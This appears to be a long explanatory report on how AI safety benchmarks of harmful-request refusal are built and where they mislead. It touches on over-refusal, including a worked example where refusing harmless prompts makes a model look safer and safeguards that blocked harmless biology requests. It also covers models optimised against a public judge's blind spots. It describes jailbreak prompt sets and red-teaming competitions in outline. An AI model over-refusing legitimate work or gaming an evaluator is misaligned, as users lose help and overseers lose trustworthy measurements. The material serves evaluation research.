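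One prompt in the adult content category was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues also compared the ten prompts on "political activities" with the OpenAI policy they were meant to test, which barred political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

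Most of the borderline prompts are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write scripts for calling constituents. A model that says yes hasn't yet written any campaign material, and if it writes a generic script, the script isn't aimed at a particular group. One prompt doesn't mention politics, and the model answered it as a question about marketing. But the policy also forbade "facilitating" campaigning, so a strict reader could count general advice as a violation, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues call these prompts borderline rather than harmless.

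Chu and colleagues published sample responses from Llama 3, a Meta model. It refused the one prompt that clearly tested the policy. It answered six of the borderline prompts, mostly in general terms, and replied to the other three with requests for more details. If a judge counted every answer as a success, the ASR for political activities would be 60%, even though the model refused the only clearly forbidden request. Chu and colleagues concluded that political activities had the highest ASR of any category on two OpenAI models, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on them. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

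Suppose 40 of the 160 prompts on a list are harmless but labelled harmful. A model answers all 40, as it should, and also answers 6 of the 120 harmful ones. Its true failure rate is 6/120, or 5%, but its measured ASR is 46/160, or 29%. A second model also answers 6 of the harmful prompts, but it refuses 30 of the harmless ones because they sound suspicious. Its ASR is 16/160, or 10%, so it looks almost three times as safe as the first model, although the only difference is that it refuses legitimate questions. Mislabelled prompts therefore exaggerate the danger and reward over-refusal.

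Other lists have similar problems. Souly and colleagues found that MaliciousInstruct, a popular set of 100 prompts, includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places. GPT-4 readily answered it. They also found prompts that no model could fulfil, such as a request for a cancer diagnosis based on "these symptoms", with no symptoms given, and a request for classified information about nuclear weapons. Impossible prompts tend to lower the ASR, unless the judge counts an empty reply as a success.

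### What careful curation can repair

One defence of fixed lists is that these faults come from bad lists, and careful researchers can write better ones. This is largely true of duplication. Golchin and Wetter found a close match for 16% of HarmBench items at the 0.85 threshold, compared with about 89% for AdvBench. The rate was only 3.5% in a same-sized sample of mathematics problems, but an evaluator can find HarmBench's remaining duplicates with a similarity check and merge them.

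Curation can also exclude requests that a model cannot fulfil and add harmless ones for comparison. Chao and colleagues made sure that every behaviour was distinct and that a model could carry it out in text. They also paired the harmful behaviours with harmless ones, which help identify models that refuse anything containing a suspicious word. They admit that some of the harmless behaviours are borderline, and that companies might disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

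Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, provide evidence that curated prompts lead to more consistent verdicts. They took five benchmarks whose categories all come from companies' usage policies, collected responses to the prompts from 13 open models, and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. The standard deviation of a model's unsafe-response rate across scoring methods was about 11 percentage points for prompts from StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench, and about 20 points for prompts from HarmEval. HarmEval's prompts were picked with a toxicity classifier because they sounded highly toxic, whereas the other two benchmarks' prompts were picked because they were specific requests that a model could fulfil.

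So choosing items for how bad they sound seems to produce a worse test, which fits the complaint about overt wording. But scoring methods can agree even if the prompts are unrealistic or cover the wrong harms, and even an 11-point spread is large when two models differ by five points.

Overt wording is harder to repair. StrongREJECT went through careful checks, and models still refused its prompts far less once the overt wording was removed. The checks may even encourage such wording, because a curator who wants every item to be clearly harmful, and every current model to refuse it, will tend to keep prompts that state their purpose. Prompts that disguise their purpose are more realistic, but people will disagree more about whether they belong on the list. HarmBench's contextual items are a reasonable compromise, because the background passage can make the harm clear without the user stating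 a harmful purpose, but they take more work to write.

Curators often avoid such arguments by leaving out the doubtful cases. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 94% disclosed uncertainty about the labels on their items. Many required a minimum level of agreement between labellers, which excludes borderline items. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the list no longer tests the cases in which an evaluator most needs guidance. The headline about the pizza-powered Tesla is the kind of response that labellers would disagree about.

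Careful researchers also disagree about what some categories contain. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models separately within each harm category and checked whether different benchmarks put them in the same order. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the analysis as exploratory, and some of the disagreement may come from the scoring methods rather than the prompts. Still, an evaluator comparing how well two models protect privacy could reach opposite conclusions with two reputable lists.

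Even a list of flawless items can produce a misleading total. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues found that a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, could not explain which HarmBench items each of 81 models passed. Treating plain, contextual and copyright requests as tests of three separate traits predicted withheld results clearly better. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. Without those items, two traits still predicted better than one, though by a smaller margin.

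Suppose, for example, that two models each fail 100 of HarmBench's 400 text items. One recites all 100 copyrighted texts and refuses everything else, while the other recites none of them but helps with 100 crimes. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%. In this case, the evaluator can easily use the published item labels to report the groups separately.

A fixed list of examples can't easily cover conversations that run over several turns. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 143 of the safety benchmarks they reviewed, or 68%, test only single exchanges. A curator can write multi-turn items, but later prompts written in advance can't take account of the model's earlier replies.

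Curation also cannot make a list complete. Hu and colleagues point out that each new risk or change of policy means writing many more examples, and that a model trained against the listed behaviours may have memorised them without becoming safer. HarmBench has 65 text items on misinformation. If none of them involves emergency warnings, a chatbot that refuses all 65 has a measured attack success rate of 0% for misinformation, even if it will write a convincing false flood warning.

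## How a fixed list ages, and ways to renew it

A list with no duplicates, no harmless prompts and good coverage can still lose its value over time. Models may improve until almost all of them pass, or the list's items may get into their training data. Developers may also change their rules so that a model should now give an answer the list counts as harmful.

### Saturation

On a saturated test, nearly all models score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) look at how close the leading models' scores are to each other rather than at any particular score, because a test can stop separating models well below 100%. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Age explained only part of this, since the rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years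 old and 42.9% among those less than two years old.

Models now score near the maximum on many safety tests. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that models averaged at least 99% on the safety tests of one evaluation framework and 97.5% on those of another. The pattern is similar on developers' own tests of content their policies forbid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, which calls the test saturated. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's older standard tests as "relatively saturated".

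Google's position is harder to determine because the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model older than the current Gemini 4, gives only the change from the previous model. That change was 0.10 percentage points for text, but the starting figure could have been 80% or 99.8%.

When models pass almost every item on a list, chance can easily decide their ranking. Suppose one model fails 1% of requests and another fails 0.5%. On a list of 400 items, the first would fail about four and the second about two. If the failures are independent, the safer model has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least as many items as the other.

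### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Once a list appears online, any later model may be trained on it. A developer can also train on the items deliberately, and Hu and colleagues warn that the model may then simply memorise them.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, calculate how this affects the reliability of a test. Their own benchmark checks whether models decline to answer from flawed documents, but the argument applies to harmful requests too. Let $n$ be the number of items, $\epsilon$ the largest error the evaluator will accept, and $\Delta$ the largest gap that has opened between the model's expected score on the old kind of item and its expected score on the requests she now cares about. As long as $\Delta$ is smaller than $\epsilon$,

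$$\Pr(\text{error} > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n(\epsilon-\Delta)^2}$$

With 1,000 items, an accepted error of five percentage points and no gap, the chance of a larger error is at most 1.3%. A gap of three points raises that limit to 90%. If the gap is five points or more, the formula gives no guarantee, however many items the list has. If the evaluator draws 1,000 fresh items for each round of testing, $\Delta$ drops out of the formula, and the chance of a larger error in any of ten rounds is at most about 13%. But this assumes that the fresh items are independent and represent the requests she cares about, and meeting those conditions is the hard part of writing them.

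OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra included a partial check for memorisation. Attacking models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that resisted only the attacker used in training would probably have learned that attacker's style.

### Labels that go out of date

Zou and colleagues expected that AdvBench might need adjusting as developers changed their models' restrictions. Anthropic made such a change in July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5. The model's safeguards matched those of the earlier Claude Fable 5, except that they let any user search source code for security flaws. They still blocked searching compiled programs for flaws, which attackers more often need to do. A list written before the change might label both requests as ones to refuse.

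Suppose a list of 400 items includes ten requests to find flaws in source code. A model that follows the new rule answers all ten and, if it refuses everything else, has an attack success rate of 2.5%, while a model that still refuses all 400 has a rate of 0%. If the leading models are within a point of each other, the outdated labels rank the model that follows the rule last among them.

A developer can also change how it enforces a rule. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had stopped too many harmless ones. Dual-use work such as virology remained off limits. StrongREJECT accepted a prompt only if the major providers' models refused it, so an overcautious safeguard could make a harmless biology question qualify for a list like this.

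Rules can also become stricter, or differ between users. OpenAI sets tighter limits on subjects including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance for users it believes are under 18, and trains its model not to engage in romantic role-play with them. A request for romantic role-play therefore needs different labels for adults and teenagers, but most listed items don't give the user's age.

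Outdated labels are easier to repair than saturation or contamination. If the list records which rule each item tests, the evaluator can find the affected items and relabel them. She can also correct old scores if she kept the models' responses.

### Comparing old tests with a fresh one

Deniz and colleagues examined whether model rankings from fixed tests hold for new prompts. Their SSP-Bench, published in September 2026, generates new tests of safety, over-refusal, privacy and factual accuracy. They ran it on 24 models and compared the results with those from aiXamine, a leaderboard they had helped to build. The aiXamine safety score combines nine fixed tests.

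A language model first proposes topics for the safety prompts. The program then retrieves incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, and the language model writes prompts based on them. Each prompt has to pass checks on its scope, label and quality. Three small models then answer the prompts. If all three refuse a prompt or all three comply, it reveals little about how models differ, so the program uses the results to guide the next round of writing.

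Eight rounds produced 4,656 candidates. A different group of models answered them, and the program selected 1,768. It favoured prompts that were difficult, unlike one another and unlike existing test items, but gave most weight to how well each prompt separated models. It measured this as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that respond safely. The value is highest, at 0.25, when half the models respond safely, and zero when all or none do. Of the selected prompts, 830 are based directly on incidents, and the other 938 are variants that the program made by changing the wording or framing of prompts.

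To check the labels, two people independently sorted 200 of the prompts into safe, unsafe and borderline, and agreed on 93.5%. Most of the 13 disagreements were about whether a prompt was borderline or unsafe, such as one that asked for a phishing email template for "security awareness training". Agreement rises to 97.5% if every borderline prompt counts as one that a model should refuse, but that decides dual-use cases in favour of refusal by definition.

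Deniz and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both tests and $D$ are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. For example, suppose one test ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, X, Z. Five of the six pairs of models are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

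The combined aiXamine safety score had a tau of −0.016 with the fresh test, so knowing which of two models had the better combined score did not help predict which would do better on the new prompts.

Most of the trouble came from combining tests that measure different things. Seven of the nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two run its responses through moderation classifiers, which look for harmful language whatever the request was. The average of the seven refusal tests had a tau of 0.670 with the fresh test, so about five in six pairs of models were ranked in the same order. The average of the two moderation tests had a weak negative correlation with the fresh test.

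Two tests could outweigh seven because the models' combined scores were close together. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of the fresh prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the moderation tests. In a plain average of nine tests, a 50-point gap on one moves the combined score by 5.6 points, and more than half of the 24 models were within 5.6 points of the leader. Deniz and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models scored badly because refusals leave little text for a classifier to flag, but it is hard to see why a response with nothing to flag should get a low score.

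The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on the five Qwen models, which took the bottom five places on the combined score but were near the top on the fresh test. On the published scores, the two tests order 85 of the 95 pairs that match a Qwen model with another model differently. Among ten non-Qwen models, the combined score had a tau of 0.467. For the same ten, the published average of HELM Safety reached 0.600, slightly above the 0.511 for its refusal tests alone, even though that average also includes a test of bias. Mixing different kinds of test caused much of the drop in correlation on aiXamine, but it doesn't always lower the correlation.

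The static refusal tests were clearly still informative. HarmBench alone had a tau of 0.644 with the fresh test on those ten models, so high scores alone are not a reason to discard an old refusal test. Still, three runs of the SSP-Bench generator agreed at about 0.93, so chance differences between batches of prompts probably don't fully explain the static tests' lower agreement with the fresh test. Four of the seven refusal tests are based on successive versions of Llama Guard, and their correlations with the fresh test rise from 0.185 for the first version to 0.366, 0.540 and 0.658. This rise could be a sign of ageing, or the newer versions of the classifier may be better judges.

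Some models scored far lower on the fresh prompts. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% safe to 51.7%. The program chose prompts on which models tend to disagree, which partly explains the lower scores, so the drop does not prove that Llama had memorised the old tests. The same selection helps explain why the gap between the best and worst models grew from 14.1 points to 47.7.

The scores of Google's smallest and largest Gemma 3 models also differed more on fresh prompts. On the static tests, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 93.3% and the largest, with 27 billion, scored 92.2%. On the fresh test, the small model scored 93.8% and the large one 85.5%, so the gap grew from 1.1 points to 8.3. The researchers read the large model's responses to a separate set of prompts and found that it often gave an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content anyway. The size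 of the large model's drop is doubtful, however, because another table in the paper gives the model's safe rate as 13.5% under the same judge.

### Harder and replacement tests

OpenAI replaced its saturated tests with harder ones called Production Benchmarks. These contain conversations representative of difficult ones with real users, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. Choosing such cases leaves room for scores to improve, but it also favours new models. Suppose models A and B each fail 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak set, where it expected earlier models to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them. It also warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't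 represent ordinary use.

Anthropic has also added harder tests. In February, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "new, higher-difficulty assessments". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported tests using both single prompts and long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. Anthropic tested the model through the API, the interface for software developers, with no added instructions, and on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions include safety guidance. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

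| Model | Single prompts, API | Single prompts, claude.ai | Self-harm conversations, API | Self-harm conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The figures are the percentages of single prompts that got a harmless response and of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. On claude.ai, the single-prompt scores are close to 100%, but there are enough prompts to reveal some differences. Opus 5 failed about three times as often as Fable 5 (1.46% against 0.46%), with margins of error of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Scores for the self-harm conversations on the API are far from 100%, but their margins of error are too wide to rank the four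 models reliably. A harder test is useful for comparing models only if it has enough items.

Developers also replace tests as they find gaps in them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its conversations about influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) with 16 broader scenarios of ten conversations each. The new test includes requests that look like ordinary editing or coding and counts partial help as harmful. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one category and merged two others, according to *Section 8*, a summary of that model's system card.

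Such changes make it risky to compare scores across reports. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on harmful requests, Mythos Preview 97.84% and Fable 5.1 94.67% on the API. Fable 5.1's measured failure rate is about 24 times that of Opus 4.5, but most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from the illegal substances category, which Anthropic had only recently added. Anthropic also grades strictly. It counted some responses that discouraged drug use as failures because they gave procedural detail.

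Anthropic and OpenAI partly solve this by publishing updated results for some older models next to those for the new one. This makes comparisons within a report reasonably fair, but it depends on the older models still being available. China's standard calls for monthly updates to the question bank, so providers would have to repeat this kind of retesting often to follow a model's progress. Outsiders would also find any of these results difficult to check because they can't examine the developers' internal test items.

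### Generated and private items

Generating new items with a program takes fewer resources to keep a test fresh, and outsiders can check the test if the researchers publish the program and each batch after use. To compare models fairly, an evaluator should run them all on the same batch. The agreement of about 0.93 between SSP-Bench runs suggests that rankings from different batches can be similar, though a model's exact score may vary.

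Checking the items takes the most work. Muhamed and colleagues had several language models write and review test items. On one benchmark, the models approved 91.0% of their own items but only 82.1% of those written by other models, so the team kept only items that every model approved. A human expert who checked samples from the two finished benchmarks still rejected about 7% of the items in one and 12% in the other. Errors at that rate could easily hide a one-point difference between models.

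Another option is to keep the items private. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, does this for the 17 benchmarks on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to keep the items out of training data. The tests still show differences between leading models. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The company also collects new attacks through public competitions. One in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times.

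Keeping the items private lets Gray Swan give the same ones to each new model, so scores stay comparable. But outsiders can't look for duplicates or harmless prompts, as Golchin and Wetter, and Chouldechova and colleagues, did with public lists. They have to trust a company that also tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers it ranks. The items also aren't fully private, because testing a model through its developer's API sends the prompts to that developer. Evaluators can let outsiders do some checking by publishing items when they retire them, although by then people will have relied on the scores.

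## Writing a policy that can be tested against

Adding new items keeps a list useful for longer, but each item still tests a single act that somebody thought to write down. A policy covers a whole class of responses. For example, if a list includes a fake flood warning and a fake product recall, a policy against false safety warnings covers both, as well as a fake gas leak warning that isn't on the list.

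### What a Llama Guard category contains

Hu and colleagues test models against the policies that come with Meta's classifier, Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023) that a classifier of this kind needs a taxonomy to name the categories and guidelines to separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each. Two companies with the same taxonomy may still have different guidelines.

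*Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a later version, defines 14 categories, most of them based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. The category "Non-Violent Crimes" covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. It names six kinds: personal crimes such as threats, financial crimes such as fraud, property crimes, drug crimes, weapons crimes and cyber crimes. A malicious request that gets a harmless answer doesn't count, because the rule is about responses.

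The verbs "enable", "encourage" and "endorse" determine how much the category forbids. In ordinary usage, a response that explains how to set up a fake charity enables fraud, and one that urges a hesitant user to go ahead encourages it. A response that calls insurance fraud fair revenge on a greedy industry endorses it, even if it gives no practical help. Other categories use different tests. The rule on sexual content forbids any response that contains erotica, while the rule on defamation covers only responses that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

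Small differences in wording can change the verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which gives developers the text to put in the classifier's instructions, uses "excuses" instead of "endorse". A response arguing that a hungry man had no choice but to steal bread excuses the theft but hardly endorses it. This version also drops personal crimes from the examples, although the list is explicitly not exhaustive. An evaluator who reports results "under the Llama Guard policy" should specify which text she used.

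Neither version lists any exceptions to the rule on non-violent crimes. The policy for the first Llama Guard, in an earlier edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, had a similar category called "Criminal Planning" that listed both what a response should not do and what it can do. A response could help people understand how criminals operate, if it wasn't detailed enough to serve as a roadmap for future crimes. It could also describe systems that prevent crime, but not in a way that showed how to defeat them. Without such exceptions, a judge must decide from the word "enable" alone whether a detailed history of a bank robbery breaks the rule.

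Policies also need rules for overlapping categories and for context. Inan and colleagues applied "Criminal Planning" only to responses that fitted no other category, so encouraging violence counted under violence alone. Their self-harm rule requires the judge to read the prompt as well as the response. If a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply that doesn't point to health resources breaks the rule, even a supportive one.

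### Sparrow's named rules

Testing against named rules is older than Llama Guard. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could look up evidence online. They based the rules on possible harms identified in earlier research, including the typology by Banko and colleagues, and then looked for cases where Sparrow broke them. Each rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening," had to be short and make sense by itself. The rule against financial advice included an exception for general questions about investment.

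In each test, a participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether Sparrow had. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. Unlike the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study, Sparrow's testers all worked from the same rules, and the researchers could see which rules the model broke most often.

Glaese and colleagues report that even with named rules, raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken one, partly because some of the requirements were ambiguous. They also describe their rules as far from comprehensive.

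### Three arguments for policies

Hu and colleagues argue that a policy covers cases nobody has listed, that an evaluator can respond to a new risk by editing a rule, and that a model can't pass by memorising test items.

The first argument is right about individual cases, but a set of policies can still miss a whole class of harm. Hu and colleagues call Llama Guard's policies exhaustive, but none of them covers false claims in general. One covers false information about elections, and another covers defamation. A chatbot that writes a convincing false flood warning may not violate any of the 14 policies, unless the judge treats the hoax as a crime. Even when a policy covers a case, someone still has to produce a prompt that tests it.

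Editing a rule is easier than building a new dataset. When Anthropic began letting users search source code for security flaws, an evaluator with a written policy could have changed one sentence of it. Llama Guard makes such changes practical because the policy is part of its instructions. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that a response violated from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the classifier to apply only the rules it was given.

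Policies can change often. The change log of Meta's *Misinformation* policy for its social media platforms has eleven dated entries between July 2023 and April 2025. Each time a rule changes, the evaluator needs labelled responses close to the new rule's boundary to check that the judge applies the rule correctly. She must also rescore old responses before comparing them with new ones. This takes much longer than editing a sentence, though it is still less work than replacing a whole list.

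Hu and colleagues offer some evidence on whether models just memorise the prompts they are trained to refuse. They found prompts that made a small Llama model break the policies, trained the model to refuse them, and then generated new prompts under the same policies. The average attack success rate fell from 21.1% to 17.5%, and to 13.7% after a second round. Some of the training therefore carried over to new prompts, but the model still failed on many of them. Retesting it only on the training prompts would probably have made it look much safer than it was.

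Policies make test items harder to memorise, but a developer can still train a model to satisfy a particular judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can optimise against a public judge as well as public prompts, which raises scores without making the model more robust. For example, if a developer uses Llama Guard in training and an evaluator then uses it as the judge, the model may have learned the classifier's blind spots.

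### How much interpreters disagree

A policy leaves the judge to decide which acts it covers, so part of the difficulty shifts from listing the acts to interpreting the policy.

One category can contain both a vague term and conflicting rules. The violence policy in *AEGIS* (2024), written for a modified version of Llama Guard, forbids vivid violent description that "arouses discomfort in the reader" but permits discussion of violent historical events. An honest account of a massacre falls under both rules, and the policy doesn't specify which takes priority.

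Policies also contain cultural assumptions. The first Llama Guard policy forbade helping people consume regulated substances, including alcohol and tobacco. Taken literally, this makes a cocktail recipe a violation. Llama Guard 4 lists prostitution among sex-related crimes, although it is legal in several countries. *AILuminate* (2025), an MLCommons safety benchmark, partly deals with this by setting a minimum standard for every region while letting evaluators switch off categories that depend on context, such as sexual content. Fixed lists contain cultural assumptions too, but the word "alcohol" in a policy is easier to notice and challenge than a rule that has to be inferred from hundreds of examples.

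Two studies from 2025 measured how much language models disagree when they interpret the same rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's model spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. They gave these requests to 12 models, scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and used the spread of scores to find the requests on which the models differed most.

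Three judge models then read the whole spec and checked responses from five OpenAI models. Of 5,000 responses, one judge marked 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, and the other two marked 35.5% and 36.5%. The long, detailed policy did not guarantee agreement. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss's kappa for all three was 0.42. That is slightly lower than the agreement on yes-or-no ratings in Ganguli and colleagues' study, where people had no definition of harm. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult.

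This level of disagreement can greatly change a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models failed in the scenarios where those models differed most. For the same responses and policy, the rate was 9.7% when a majority of judges had to object and 49.4% when one objection was enough.

Some of the disputes concern misinformation. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge found no falsehood in it, while another thought the omissions violated the requirement to be factual. In a different scenario, a judge could not decide whether a disclaimer made a response to a sensitive request acceptable, and the pizza-powered Tesla raises the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than mistakes. They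 also found conflicts between principles. Under the spec, models must assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information, so for some requests no response clearly satisfies both.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested shorter rules, using 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, the models disagreed in more than half the conversations. For two, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

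One dissent among five judges is a fairly sensitive measure. If each judge departed from the common view at random 10% of the time, at least one would dissent in about 41% of conversations. Many of the rules are also broader than anything in Llama Guard, so the results apply more to statements of principle than to bans on specific content.

He and colleagues then tried to reword five of the rules. They gave one judge model 12 different approaches to interpretation, based on how courts read laws. One approach kept closely to the text, for example, while another looked to the rule's purpose. To measure disagreement about a conversation $s$, they used entropy:

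$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of the 12 interpretations that reach verdict $y$. $D(s)$ is 0 if all 12 reach the same verdict, about 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly between "complies" and "breaks the rule". A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept versions that reduced disagreement. On 5,000 conversations, average entropy ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 for the original rules and was below 0.10 for the best revisions.

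One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty", among other things. The revised rule required it not to promote or condone them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader might say it breaks the original rule, but it clearly follows the revised one. Evaluators should therefore word their policies as prohibitions where they can.

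Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new torture rule requires less, since a model can comply by staying neutral. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. For example, a ban on the word "hibiscus" would bring entropy to zero. The 12 interpretations also came from one model, so people or other models might disagree more about the revised rules.

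### Drafting a misinformation policy

Misinformation is especially hard to define. Meta says it can't list everything its policy prohibits because facts change and people have different information, and it considers a simple ban on "misinformation" unenforceable. Its policy instead describes particular kinds of false claim, such as those about when, where and how to vote. Meta also recognises that people use falsehood harmlessly in jokes, satire and exaggeration.

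An evaluator testing a public chatbot might begin with the rule below. The rule and the revision that follows it are examples, not any organisation's policy.

> *Illustrative policy, first draft.* A response breaks this policy if it presents a false claim in a form that readers could take for fact.

Suppose she applies the draft to three responses. It allows the headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, which is followed by a note that the story is false. It also allows a column labelled as satire in which a town council puts a goose in charge of traffic. It forbids a notice, written in the style of an election office, that sends voters in a real town to the wrong polling place. All three results seem right.

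The draft fails once she changes the notice slightly. If the chatbot adds the note it gave with the headline, the draft allows the notice, because a reader of the full response would know that it is false. But the user can delete the note and distribute the rest. The draft also forbids harmless errors, such as the wrong year for a medieval battle, so a test of dangerous misinformation would partly test general knowledge.

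Llama Guard 4's elections rule handles the disclaimer better because it covers any response that contains false information about voting procedures, whatever else the response contains. But it doesn't cover other misinformation, and it could count an article that quotes a false voting date in order to correct it. The evaluator can keep the idea of ignoring disclaimers and add an exception for corrections:

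> *Illustrative policy, second draft.* A response breaks this policy if it contains a false claim that (1) someone could reasonably believe if they saw it without the rest of the conversation and without any label or disclaimer, and (2) could lead someone who acted on it to lose a vote, lose money or come to physical harm. A response may repeat a false claim to correct it or explain why it is false.

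| Response | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza-powered Tesla headline, with a note that it is false | Allowed | Allowed |
| Labelled satire about a goose in charge of traffic | Allowed | Allowed |
| False polling-place notice | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same notice, with a note that it is false | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Wrong year for a medieval battle | Forbidden | Allowed |
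| Article correcting a false voting date | Allowed | Allowed |

The second draft still leaves some difficult cases. Suppose a column labelled as satire announces that the town now accepts votes by text message. Without the label, some people could believe it and lose their vote, so the draft forbids it. The evaluator may accept this, since people share screenshots without their labels, or she may think the draft bans too much legitimate satire. The draft also allows the curriculum that omits evolution, because leaving something out isn't a false claim. And "could reasonably believe" may mean something different for a child than for an adult.

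The judge also needs accurate facts. Meta warns that some of Llama Guard 4's categories, including elections and defamation, may require up-to-date facts that the classifier lacks. If a planned test asks where to vote, the evaluator can give the judge the correct polling place along with the response. This is harder when the prompts are open-ended and she can't predict which claims the model will make.

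### Agreeing on the details before testing

A policy needs examples to show what it forbids and what it permits. To adapt Llama Guard to a new policy, Inan and colleagues could add two to four examples for each category, including safe ones that closely resembled violations. Meta's misinformation policy gives similar examples for vaccines. Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does nothing to prevent the disease, but allows the statement that people can still catch COVID-19 after vaccination and should therefore keep their distance. Such examples help people interpret the rule without limiting the test to the cases listed. In her own policy, the evaluator could list the polling-place notice with its disclaimer as forbidden and the article that corrects a false date as permitted.

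An evaluator should decide how to classify boundary cases before she sees any results, because otherwise she could choose the rule that makes her preferred model look safer. Suppose she collects 1,000 responses from each of two models. Model A produces 20 clear violations and 60 believable false claims with disclaimers, while model B produces 40 clear violations and 10 such claims. If claims with disclaimers count as violations, A fails 8% of the time and B fails 5%. If they don't, A fails 2% and B fails 4%.

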